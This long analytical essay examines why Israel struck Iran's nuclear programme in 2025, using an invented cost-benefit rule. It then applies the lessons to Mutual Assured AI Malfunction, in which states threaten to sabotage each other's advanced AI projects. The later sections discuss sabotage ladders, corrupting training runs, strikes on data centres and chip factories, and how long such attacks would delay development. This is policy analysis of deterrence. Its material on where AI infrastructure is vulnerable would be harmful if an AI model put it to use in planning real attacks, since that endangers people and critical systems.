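On this view, the stakes, B, had risen because Iran had resumed work on a weapon, and Israel's discovery of that work persuaded leaders who would otherwise have waited. This explanation does not require conclusive evidence of a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Iranian bomb would do Israel 1,000 units of harm, and that weapons research raises the chance of a successful secret dash from 10 percent to 25 percent. B then rises from 100 to 250, which was enough in the earlier table to justify even the costly attack.

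Iran seems to have resumed some of its nuclear weapons work. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* reports that American and Israeli intelligence noticed the first signs around March 2024, when Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives research. American intelligence regularly said that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable bomb until that July, when it dropped the statement. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to build a crude bomb, presumably because this would be faster.

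Israeli analysts found this more alarming than the Americans did. According to the BESA Center, Israeli military intelligence reported in January 2025 that Iran had reassembled its "weapon group", a team of scientists working in secret on how to detonate a bomb. Israeli officials believed the scientists were again studying multi-point detonation, which sets off explosives simultaneously at many points around a bomb's core. The Jerusalem Post writes that the time Iran needed to make a weapon may have fallen from two years to one, or even to several months.

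American analysts drew a milder conclusion from much the same evidence. William Burns, the CIA director, said in October 2024 that there was no evidence that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, and that he was "reasonably confident" of detecting such work early (Davenport, 2024, *Under U.S. Pressure, Israel Avoids Iran Nuclear Targets*). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israeli officials privately agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, told Shih and colleagues that there was never a "smoking gun", although some of the research was hard to explain as civilian.

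The two sides therefore disagreed less about what Iran was doing than about how much it mattered that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. John Ratcliffe, who succeeded Burns as CIA director, compared Iran to a football team that had advanced 99 yards and was unlikely to stop there. Just Security's *Why War?* explains that a threat combines capability with intent, so two governments can see different dangers in the same facts. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, thought the real disagreement was between intelligence analysts and politicians. In his speech on June 13, printed by Israel Hayom (2025), Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon in "a very short time", but added that this might mean a year.

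The timing is also evidence against new intelligence as the main cause. The BESA Center dates the decision to late 2024 and the report on the weapon group to January 2025. MENA's *Netanyahu says he gave order to take out Iran’s nuclear program* reports that Netanyahu justified his November order only by predicting that Iran would rush towards a bomb after losing its allies. If he was right, Israel's victory over Hezbollah lowered the cost of attacking Iran but also made an Iranian bomb more likely. Nephew also found it unsurprising that Iran moved back towards a bomb after such defeats.

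Biden had much of the same intelligence and did not attack. Ravid (2025), in *Biden Discussed Plans to Strike Iran Nuclear Sites*, reports that Biden's national security adviser gave him options for a strike if Iran moved towards a weapon before he left office. Some of his aides argued that Iran's nuclear progress made a strike imperative and its weakness made one possible, but Biden made no final decision. His restraint suggests that the evidence alone did not force a government to act. It does not prove that Israel's fears were exaggerated, because an Iranian bomb would endanger Israel more than the United States.

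Israel's fear that it might not detect an Iranian rush to build a bomb is also hard to reconcile with how much it knew. Israel had agents inside Natanz and Fordow and tracked individual scientists to their homes. Shortly before the attack, the Jerusalem Post's sources had said that Iran was still not very close to a point of no return.

Iran's missile production increased the threat to Israel separately from the nuclear programme. Zamir, the Israeli chief of staff, named it among the developments that "compelled" Israel to strike. But Israel had said that its October raid crippled production, and within months it was warning of tens of thousands of missiles, so its public estimates are a poor measure of what its leaders believed.

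The war of 2026 is another reason to doubt that fear of an imminent bomb was decisive. By then Israel and the United States had wrecked the main enrichment plants and killed many of the scientists, so the immediate nuclear danger was probably smaller than in June 2025. Israel attacked anyway, with larger aims. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser to Netanyahu, said in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strikes in Iran* that ending Iran's nuclear ambitions was mainly the American motive, while Israel wanted to remove the whole network of forces that Iran had built around it.

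### Greater resolve after October 7

Many Israelis concluded from October 7 that they had relied too much on deterrence, because Hamas attacked when they had believed it was afraid to. According to the resolve explanation, Israel's leaders then stopped tolerating threats they had once hoped to deter and became willing to take greater risks to remove them. In the rule, this means that k fell. Brewer writes that Israel's tolerance of risk "became fundamentally different", and thinks this partly explains why Iran's threats failed to deter Israel.

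Itai Shapira, a reserve brigadier general who spent more than 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, calls the new approach "Ultra-Prevention". His *On the Evolving Security Doctrine* (2026) defines it as stopping almost every threat from developing, at almost any cost. He notes that Israel kept troops in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria to stop enemies from rebuilding there. These deployments are useful evidence because a government that had only become more afraid of Iran's nuclear programme would have had less reason to take new risks in so many other places. The Stimson Center's *Israel's Strategic Consensus on Iran and Its Risks* adds that the post-October 7 approach does not depend on Netanyahu and would probably outlast him.

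The breadth of the June attack also fits this explanation. The Modern War Institute's *What Will Israel's Strikes Against Iran Achieve* argues that a proportional answer to Iran's nuclear violations would have resembled the 1981 raid on Iraq with a few more targets. Israel instead killed Iran's senior commanders, much as it had killed Hezbollah's. But a cautious government might have chosen the same targets, since killing commanders and destroying launchers also reduces retaliation.

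Israel's decision not to attack Hezbollah in the days after October 7 suggests that its resolve did not rise at once. On October 11, 2023, Gallant and the army proposed a large surprise attack on Hezbollah that included killing Nasrallah. According to L'Orient Today's *Gallant reveals rejected plan for large-scale attack against Hezbollah*, Netanyahu and the Biden administration rejected it. In an interview quoted by Israel National News, Gallant recalls Netanyahu pointing at Tel Aviv's towers and saying that Hezbollah would destroy them all. Gallant has reason to make Netanyahu look timid, but Gadi Eisenkot, who sat in the war cabinet, confirms that he and Benny Gantz persuaded the cabinet to wait.

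The Jerusalem Post describes Netanyahu gradually changing from one of the most hesitant leaders in October 2023 to "the leading hawk on all fronts" a year later. He became bolder while Israel was winning, which suggests he was learning that war was less damaging than he had feared. Jewish Journal's *Why Did Israel Suddenly Attack* notes that when Israel finally struck Hezbollah, the buildings remained standing. A leader who learns this lowers his estimate of R and can act more boldly with the same k. Netanyahu also had a personal reason to accept more risk. Lerman argues in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that he wanted the attack on Iran, rather than the failure of October 7, to define his legacy.

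Resolve can also grow when the decision-makers change. Gantz and Eisenkot, who worried most about escalation in April 2024, left the government that June. In November, Netanyahu replaced Gallant with Israel Katz, who had less military experience and less power to object. The Jerusalem Post counts the loss of these moderating figures among the largest changes before the attack. It probably mattered less than it seems, because the military and intelligence chiefs also came to support a strike. A senior defence official told The Jerusalem Post in November 2024 that "the entire defense establishment" now agreed on a strike, whereas many of its members had opposed Netanyahu in 2009. The earlier objections had largely concerned Israel's capabilities and Iran's retaliation, so defence officials could have changed their minds simply because both had changed.

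In *The New Security Strategy* (2026), Ofer Shelah, a former member of parliament who worked on security strategy, rejects the idea that Israel used to rely on restraint. He points out that Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, discussed preventive strikes with his government in 1953, and that the army's 2018 strategy included prevention. He thinks Israel left Hamas alone before October 7 because its leaders considered the group useful for keeping Gaza quiet and weakening the Palestinian Authority. Shelah agrees that Israel now uses force more widely, and he thinks this is dangerous. His argument shows that Israel's willingness to strike first was not new, but it leaves open whether Israel had become willing to accept greater losses or risks to do so.

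### A lower political price under Trump

The last explanation is that Trump's return removed most of the political price, P, of attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and so made an attack worthwhile. That price would have been high under Biden, who said publicly in October 2024 that the United States would not support such an attack. The Jerusalem Post called the American pressure "extraordinary" and wrote that Washington had probably combined the offer of a THAAD missile-defence battery with threats about weapons deliveries. Israel also wanted American permission to fly over some countries on the way to Iran.

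Trump had urged Israel to hit Iran's nuclear sites as a candidate. After Netanyahu visited him in February 2025, the American military drew up options with Israel that ranged from refuelling Israeli aircraft to leading the attack, according to Just Security. Brewer judges that Trump's willingness to approve the attack and Israel's hope that he would join it were "likely crucial".

Trump was not always permissive, though. In April 2025 he opposed a strike planned for May, sent General Kurilla to tell Israel to stand down, and refused to give Netanyahu bombs that could reach Fordow. In May he made a separate truce with the Houthis that left them free to keep firing at Israel. The Jerusalem Post suggests that without this truce Israel might have delayed the attack or never launched it. By its account, Israeli leaders trusted Trump less when they attacked than they had in January.

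Trump's unreliability may have encouraged the attack by lowering W, the value of waiting. Lerman thinks Israel held back that spring because it hoped for an American strike, rather than because of American warnings. When Israel's leaders began to doubt that Trump would either attack or get a good agreement, they had less to wait for. Trump could therefore make an Israeli attack more attractive both by tolerating it and by giving Israel reason to doubt his diplomacy.

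It is uncertain how much American opposition Israel would have accepted in 2025. Officials told Shih and colleagues that by March they had decided to attack with or without American participation. Yet in April some Israeli officials complained to The Jerusalem Post that Netanyahu was too intent on attacking only with direct American involvement. Israel also never had to attack despite a firm American veto, which would have been very different from attacking without American participation.

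### Israel's restraint in late 2024

A purely military explanation based on lower costs has the most trouble accounting for the period after October 26, 2024. Israel had seriously considered striking Iran's nuclear sites from the moment Iran attacked on October 1. The air force had gained confidence from long-range raids on Yemen, and on September 8 Israeli commandos had destroyed an underground site in Syria. But Israeli sources told Israel Hayom (*Israel plots impactful yet measured Iran response*, 2024) that a limited strike would not wipe out Iran's nuclear knowledge and equipment, and might lead to a long exchange of missiles. Top officials also wanted American approval and help with missile defence. They did not get approval, so Israel hit air defences and missile plants instead.

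The raid changed the assessment of some top Israeli officials. The Jerusalem Post reports that they had previously thought destroying the nuclear sites was possible only in the best case, but afterwards thought they could do it "with very high confidence". Biden's officials objected again, and Israel still held back.

Take the cheaper attack from the earlier invented example, with p = 0.7, B = 100, A = 5, R = 20 and k = 1. Raise the political price P from 10 to 50 and suppose that waiting has no value, so W = 0. The attack is then worth

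**0.7 × 100 − 1 × (5 + 20 + 50) = −5**

and the government holds back. If P falls to 10, the attack is worth 35 and the government strikes, with no change in its resolve, its stakes or the military balance. Israel's restraint therefore counts against an explanation that considers only military costs, but fits one that includes the political price.

Jonathan Panikoff, a former American intelligence officer for the Middle East, says in The Times of Israel's *How Biden pushed Israel to limit its retaliatory strike on Iran* that American pressure was "critically important" and that Israel would otherwise have decided very differently. Netanyahu denied that pressure had kept Israel from hitting Iran's oil and gas and said Israel had chosen its targets according to its own interests, though a prime minister would probably say this whether or not it was true.

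Israel had other reasons to wait besides American pressure. The Jerusalem Post points out that Biden had only weeks left to punish Israel after the election, and attributes the delay mainly to events in Lebanon and Gaza. Hezbollah was still firing, Hamas held about 100 hostages, and most top officials thought that a war with Iran would have endangered the deals that ended the fighting in Lebanon and returned 33 hostages. R was therefore probably higher than 20 until the ceasefire of November 27. If R was 45 and P only 30, the attack would have been worth −10.

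Israeli officials also expected Trump to accept an attack in 2025, so W was not zero. Suppose they thought there was an 80 percent chance that he would accept the same attack, with political damage of 10, and that they would otherwise lose the opportunity. Waiting would then have been worth 0.8 × 35, or 28. With R at 20, an immediate attack would have been better only if its political damage was below 17, so even fairly mild pressure from Biden could have been enough to make waiting the better choice.

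Some Israelis thought waiting was a mistake. Kobi Michael and Gabi Siboni, both former senior military officials, proposed attacking just before Trump's inauguration, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Former Israeli Military Officials Float Audacious Plan To Strike Iran*. The senior defence official who described the new consensus rejected the charge that October 26 had been the last chance. By the spring, Trump was negotiating with Iran, and The Jerusalem Post suggested that some officials might have favoured striking during the transition had they foreseen the talks.

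The resolve explanation also has to account for this restraint. If October 7 had lowered k from 1 to 0.4, an attack with a political penalty of 50 would have been worth 70 − 0.4 × 75, or 40, so Israel should have struck unless it had a reason to wait. Good prospects under Trump would have been such a reason. With a penalty of 10, the same attack would be worth 56, and an 80 percent chance of that is worth about 45, more than the 40 from striking at once. Israel's restraint in late 2024 therefore shows that easy access was not enough to produce an attack, but not how resolute Israel had become.

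### Whether Israel made its own window

Lower costs and greater resolve may be parts of the same explanation, because Israel lowered many of the costs itself by taking large risks in 2024. When it escalated against Hezbollah in September, its leaders reportedly expected heavy losses, and Shapira notes that they could not count on American support. The escalation succeeded, and Israel then raided Iran in October. The BESA Center says that the long war "created the essential conditions" for the attack of June 2025. A government as cautious as Israel's was in 2012 might not have taken those risks, and the costs of attacking Iran might then have stayed higher.

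With the invented numbers, if Israel had left Hezbollah alone, R would have stayed at 60 instead of falling to 20. Even with good access and a political penalty of only 10, attacking Iran would have been worth 70 − 75, or −5, so Israel would have held back. On this view, Israel's resolve was decisive in September 2024 and did not need to be any greater by June 2025.

The strongest evidence for this objection is that Netanyahu rejected a similar gamble in October 2023 but accepted one in September 2024, although both governments still expected a destructive war. Gallant told Ynet that his earlier plan also combined explosives in Hezbollah's pagers and radios with an attack on Nasrallah. But by September 2024 the stakes in the north were higher and the army was better prepared, so Netanyahu's change of mind does not necessarily mean greater resolve.

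Israel also worked to make attacking Iran politically easier. Small Wars Journal's *Caught in its Own Doctrine* (2026) argues that Netanyahu lobbied for the 2026 war and persuaded Trump to join. According to Shih and colleagues, Israel also began systematically destroying air defences in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq after the autumn 2024 order, to clear the way for its bombers. By then it was deliberately making an attack on Iran easier.

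Other parts of the opportunity, such as the inaccuracy of Iran's missiles and Trump's election, had little to do with Israel's willingness to take risks. There is also no good evidence that Israel had an attack on Iran in mind when it escalated in Lebanon. Its willingness to take risks did lower the costs of the later attack, but partly by accident.

### How far each explanation goes

Lower military costs were probably necessary for the 2025 attack, but they were not sufficient. Israel held back in late 2024 even though it thought it could destroy Iran's nuclear sites. Its leaders never seriously considered bombing them in April 2024, six months after October 7, when Hezbollah was intact and Iran's S-300s were working. Only much greater resolve or much higher stakes could have outweighed the costs at that point, and Israel had shown no sign of either.

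A lower risk of American punishment was not sufficient either. Trump was also president from 2017 to 2021, and Israel did not attack then, though Iran was further from a bomb for most of that time. It is less certain that Israel needed him to return. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, Israel would have had no friendlier president to wait for, and it might have attacked before she took office. But Israel gave way to Washington in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and went ahead only when Trump was unlikely to punish it. Of the other changes, American tolerance is therefore the most likely to have been necessary.

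Iran's nuclear progress gave Israel its main reason to attack, but the rise in stakes during 2024 was neither clearly necessary nor sufficient for the attack. In March 2022 American officials thought Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb in a week, and Israel did not attack. In late 2024 Israel knew about the new weapons research and still waited. With the low costs in the invented example, the attack was worthwhile even at the old stakes. If ministers expected hundreds or thousands of deaths, however, R was much higher than 20. At R = 60 and P = 10, the attack is justified only if B exceeds about 107, so even a small rise from 100 could have been decisive.

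October 7 was not sufficient to make Israel attack its strongest enemies, because four days later its leaders chose not to attack Hezbollah. Greater resolve may still have been necessary for the escalation in Lebanon, and so indirectly for the attack on Iran. There is less reason to think that Israel needed a further increase in resolve between September 2024 and June 2025. The casualty forecast is the best evidence of such an increase, but it is also consistent with a greater fear of Iran. The war of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because the United States joined from the start and most of the economic damage fell on the Gulf states. Israel has not yet chosen to attack Iran when it expected both great harm to itself and disapproval from Washington.

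## Whether threats against AI projects would wait for windows

Israel threatened to attack Iran's nuclear programme for more than a decade, but did so openly only when an attack had become less dangerous and Washington seemed unlikely to punish Israel for it. Some writers on AI policy expect governments to make similar threats against each other's most advanced AI projects, and a few think they should. If governments carried out such threats only when a rival was weak, the rival would have less reason to respect any limit they set.

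### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons its rivals could not match, or find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in reply.

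Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder. A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that moving up in steps gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether milder measures are enough.

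Hendrycks's main example of a development that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Each generation of AI could design a better one, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that states discuss the steps of escalation in advance, accept inspections and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that alarm their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can set up something more stable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, because a state would sabotage its rival before the rival succeeded, rather than retaliate after an attack.

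### The argument from Iran

Israel's long delay makes the comparison less reassuring than it looks. An argument that MAIM would work no better runs as follows:

1. States carry out threats of preventive attack only when doing so costs them little.
2. There will be times when attacking a rival's AI project costs little.
3. Such a time will come before the project succeeds.
4. States will therefore attack when their rival is weak, rather than when it crosses a line.

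Any of the premises could be false, and the effect on MAIM depends on which one is. If states are willing to accept severe consequences, they may attack as soon as the rival crosses the line, as MAIM requires. If attacking an AI project always has severe consequences for the attacker, or stops having them only after the project has succeeded, states will never attack and the threat is empty.

### Whether states act only when it is cheap

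Israel's restraint in 2012 and April 2024 supports the claim that states wait until they expect low losses from a strike, but only if "low" means low relative to what is at stake. Israel seems to have expected heavy losses both when it escalated against Hezbollah and when it attacked Iran. In the rule for deciding when to strike, a large enough B justifies almost any losses. People who expect MAIM put B very high because they think a state that loses the AI race may not survive as an independent power.

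Covert sabotage may not need a window. Israel apparently relied on cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination while it thought an air attack on Iran was too dangerous. A state can deny such attacks, so it risks less retaliation. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with every current norm.

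*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the race to build artificial general intelligence as a game between the United States and China. The term usually means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In the simplest version of the game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and neither has to wait for the other to become weak.

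Sabotage of this kind might not achieve much, though. MIRI's analyst reports that in tabletop exercises simulating a future crisis, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and AI progress slowed but continued. A few exercises are weak evidence, but the record in Iran is similar. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, but it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a state may run out of methods, because each attack uses one up and defences improve. A government that wanted to stop a rival's project, rather than just slow it, would probably still have to consider an open attack.

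### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Israel had less to fear from retaliation in 2025 because Hezbollah was so weak. The United States, China and Russia deter attacks on their territory mainly with their own nuclear weapons, which they would still have if all their allies collapsed or they lost their air defences. So the weaknesses that made Iran easier to attack would matter much less for a nuclear-armed state.

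AI itself might change this by helping an attacker find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. James Fearon, who helped formalise the commitment problem, thinks that unlikely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even AGI could not give an attacker much confidence in a disarming first strike. The attacker could never test the operation realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. Even if the attacker had perfect missile defences, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or release them from undersea drones near the attacker's ports.

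Fearon's argument also weakens the motive for attacking. If superintelligence cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power has less reason to fear a rival that acquires it. If he is wrong, the threatened country has a much stronger motive, but it would still be attacking a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear could also lead to war.

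Governments would have to consider the risk that an attack on data centres would lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm and a rival's superintelligence 100, and that an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing the latter. Other harms aside, the attack would then prevent an average of 50 units of harm, so it makes sense only if it carries less than a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. If leaders think domination by the rival would be as bad as nuclear war, they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is about which of these comparisons leaders would make.

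Specialists' forecasts differ accordingly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI, and Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers at the other. Delaney is in between. He breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three claims, taking China as the attacker for simplicity:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
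|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70 percent |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks | about 60 percent |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60 percent |

Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The second estimate includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and Delaney thinks missile strikes are much less likely than either, so his figures are consistent with a low chance of open war.

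The abstract of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also calls the probability of war low, and says a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Israel's attack on Iran looks more like an attempt to preserve a monopoly, because Israel is widely believed to have the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East and attacked to keep a weaker rival from catching up.

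Israel could wait for Iran to become weaker, but MAIM usually concerns a country that is behind in AI and threatens the leader. The leader's cyber defences and armed forces may improve along with its AI, so the country behind has reason to expect worse odds every year. Its window would be closing from the start, and it would have to attack early or give up the idea.

China might well give up a threat against American AI projects. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it can and concentrate on using the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Russia has fewer such options. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

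### Data centres in wars about something else

Governments may be much more willing to attack AI projects if they are already at war with the host country. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its government. Delaney agrees that such attacks would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The attacker would already be suffering retaliation and would have little diplomatic goodwill left to lose, so attacking data centres would bring fewer further consequences than starting a war over them. It might still hesitate, since both countries would have reason to avoid attacking each other's homelands.

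Iran attacked data centres with drones on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against it. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack shut down two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, and that Iran said it had targeted the data centres deliberately. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

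The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks and payment systems were among those affected. Drones had therefore seriously disrupted sites owned by one of the world's richest companies, in a country with good air defences.

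The attack is still poor evidence for MAIM. Iran was retaliating against the Gulf states and the United States in a much wider campaign, and it does not appear to have been trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing Iran. But the attack does suggest that AI projects in the Gulf would be easier to attack than those in America or China, and that they might be attacked because of a war unrelated to AI. A developer in the Gulf that had crossed no line could be hit while one in a nuclear-armed country that had crossed several was left alone.

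### What strikes on compute would achieve

Even an easy attack achieves little if the developer recovers quickly. A published model estimates how long military strikes on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, would delay a country's progress towards superintelligence. It combines forecasts of how fast compute will grow and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strikes, as the United States restricts its access to chips. The model covers only attacks on compute and chip production, not measures such as killing researchers, as Israel did in Iran.

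| Attack | Effect on development in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90 percent of the country's existing compute | Very little delay |
| Destroy advanced chip factories instead | Delay up to nearly ten times longer, if the attack comes early |
| Do both | Maximum delay not much longer, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90 percent of new compute | Much longer delay |

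The overall estimated delay is roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, none of these options delays it by more than three years.

Destroying data centres achieves little because factories keep making chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 units of compute and will receive another 100 over the next year and 200 the year after. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10. It has 110 a year later and reaches 200 about five months later than it would have without the attack. If the attacker instead cuts deliveries by 90%, the country has 130 units after two years rather than 400.

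Attacks on chip factories work best before most of the chips a developer needs have been made. Once the developer has the chips, an attacker has to strike its data centres instead. But a government that strikes years in advance has little evidence that the project is dangerous, and may struggle to convince its allies or even its own officials. If it waits for better evidence, the attack will achieve less. Israel faced a milder version of this problem when Iran moved centrifuges into Fordow long before anyone could show that it was building a bomb.

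The defender can also make up for lost compute by giving its leading AI company a larger share of what remains. Suppose that company has 25 percent of a country's compute, and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government then gives the company 90 percent of what is left, it has 45 percent of the original total. In the model, such reallocation almost cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the most advanced chips are made, could even speed up the leading American project if it frightened the US government into concentrating the country's compute.

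These results depend heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to rebuild. Investors might not want to fund data centres that a foreign power had just bombed, though a government could pay instead. The estimates also assume that AI speeds up AI research. If progress depended more on chips and less on AI-written improvements, the same attack would cause a longer delay.

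An attacker would need to hit several dozen sites, many with more than one building. Israel hit more sites than that in its first waves of strikes on Iran, but Iran had weak air defences and no nuclear weapons. In the model, a Chinese attack on the United States is almost infeasible because China would have more targets to destroy and less ability to reach them. China also depends on imported chips, so attacking the factories that make them would damage its own AI industry.

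A delay of one to five years is close to what Israelis in 2012 expected an attack on Iran to achieve. Israel was at war with Iran again less than nine months after the attack of June 2025. A government that attacked a rival's AI project might likewise have to attack again, and a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate each time.

### What could open or close a window

AI projects are easier to attack because developers currently put much of their compute in a few very large sites, and the whole industry depends on perhaps ten factories for its most advanced chips and packaging. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too big and produce too much heat to go underground easily. Fordow could fit inside a mountain, but a large data centre also needs a huge supply of power and cooling.

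Developers could reduce their exposure by spreading training across many smaller sites or by building chip factories in more countries. Wildeford and Delaney think hidden or underground data centres may become possible, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project in the near term would take so much time and effort that its developer would fall behind. Both views could be right, because protecting a project slows its developer at first but may close the window for a physical attack once the work is finished.

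Cyber capability is harder to predict. A sudden improvement in a country's ability to hack computer systems could let it damage a rival's project without using missiles. That window would last only until the rival repaired its systems or gained the same ability. Better defences could remove the option just as quickly. A country that led in AI might well lead in cyber defence too, which would make it hardest to sabotage when its rivals had most reason to try.

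### How long a state could wait

Israel attacked more than 13 years after Barak warned that Iran might soon enter a "zone of immunity". It could wait that long partly because Iran's leaders stopped short of building a bomb. A company racing to build superintelligence has no similar reason to stop just before it succeeds, unless its government or a rival makes it stop.

AI is also advancing quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated in January that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 110 days. In March 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a person about an hour, and public models can now do some that take 27 hours.

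If that pace continued, the length of task would nearly quadruple in seven months, the time between Netanyahu's order to prepare an attack and the attack. In three years it would grow about a thousandfold. These figures come largely from software tasks and provide little direct evidence about military power, and the pace may change. But a government that expected a similar pace could not count on waiting a decade for its rival to become weak.

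A government trying to stop an AI project might have much less time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections give months to years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, while some of their critics think it could take only days or weeks. Barnett and Scher borrow the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, and argue that states must be able to detect and stop a forbidden project before it can reach dangerous capabilities. If breakout takes six months, a government that needs seven to plan an attack would be too late, whatever the risks of attacking, so it would need to have a plan ready beforehand.

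A state that succeeds before anyone attacks might also remove the option of attacking for good. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that such a state could use its new abilities to block an attack, giving it "a veto power" over MAIM. The weakest part of the argument from Iran is therefore the claim that a low-risk opportunity to attack will come in time. That claim is most plausible if AI progress slows or covert sabotage delays it by several years. If rivals stay close behind the leader, they may have no need to attack.

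### What waiting does to deterrence

If a developer knows that its rivals will attack only when it is weak, it has more reason to become strong than to stop its project. It could speed up its work while its rivals were distracted, short of weapons or unable to reach its data centres. It could also use that time to harden the data centres, as Iran did with its enrichment plants.

An AI developer that has crossed several lines without consequences might also mistake its rivals' silence for acceptance. Iran similarly enriched uranium to 60 percent for four years before Israel openly attacked its programme, but those years were a poor guide to the danger it faced once its allies and air defences had weakened. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and that Washington might wrongly dismiss a threat against its AI projects as another empty warning.

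AI makes this worse because progress is gradual. Developers can add compute and automate more of their research a little each month, without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds the largest problems with those about the line itself. These require that rivals can describe the line, monitor it and be sure that nobody can build the forbidden system without crossing it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

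Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. They point out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no country has taken down the American power grid to find out where the limit is. This shows that a vague threat can coexist with restraint, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and a blackout is a much clearer event than another month of AI research.

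They also argue that early, limited sabotage would warn a developer that it had gone too far. If the developer then hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know more about its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Iran is a discouraging precedent, because years of sabotage and assassination did not persuade it to stop enriching or make Israel willing to attack openly before 2025. Limited attacks can show that a state is hostile without showing that it will accept the losses of a larger war.

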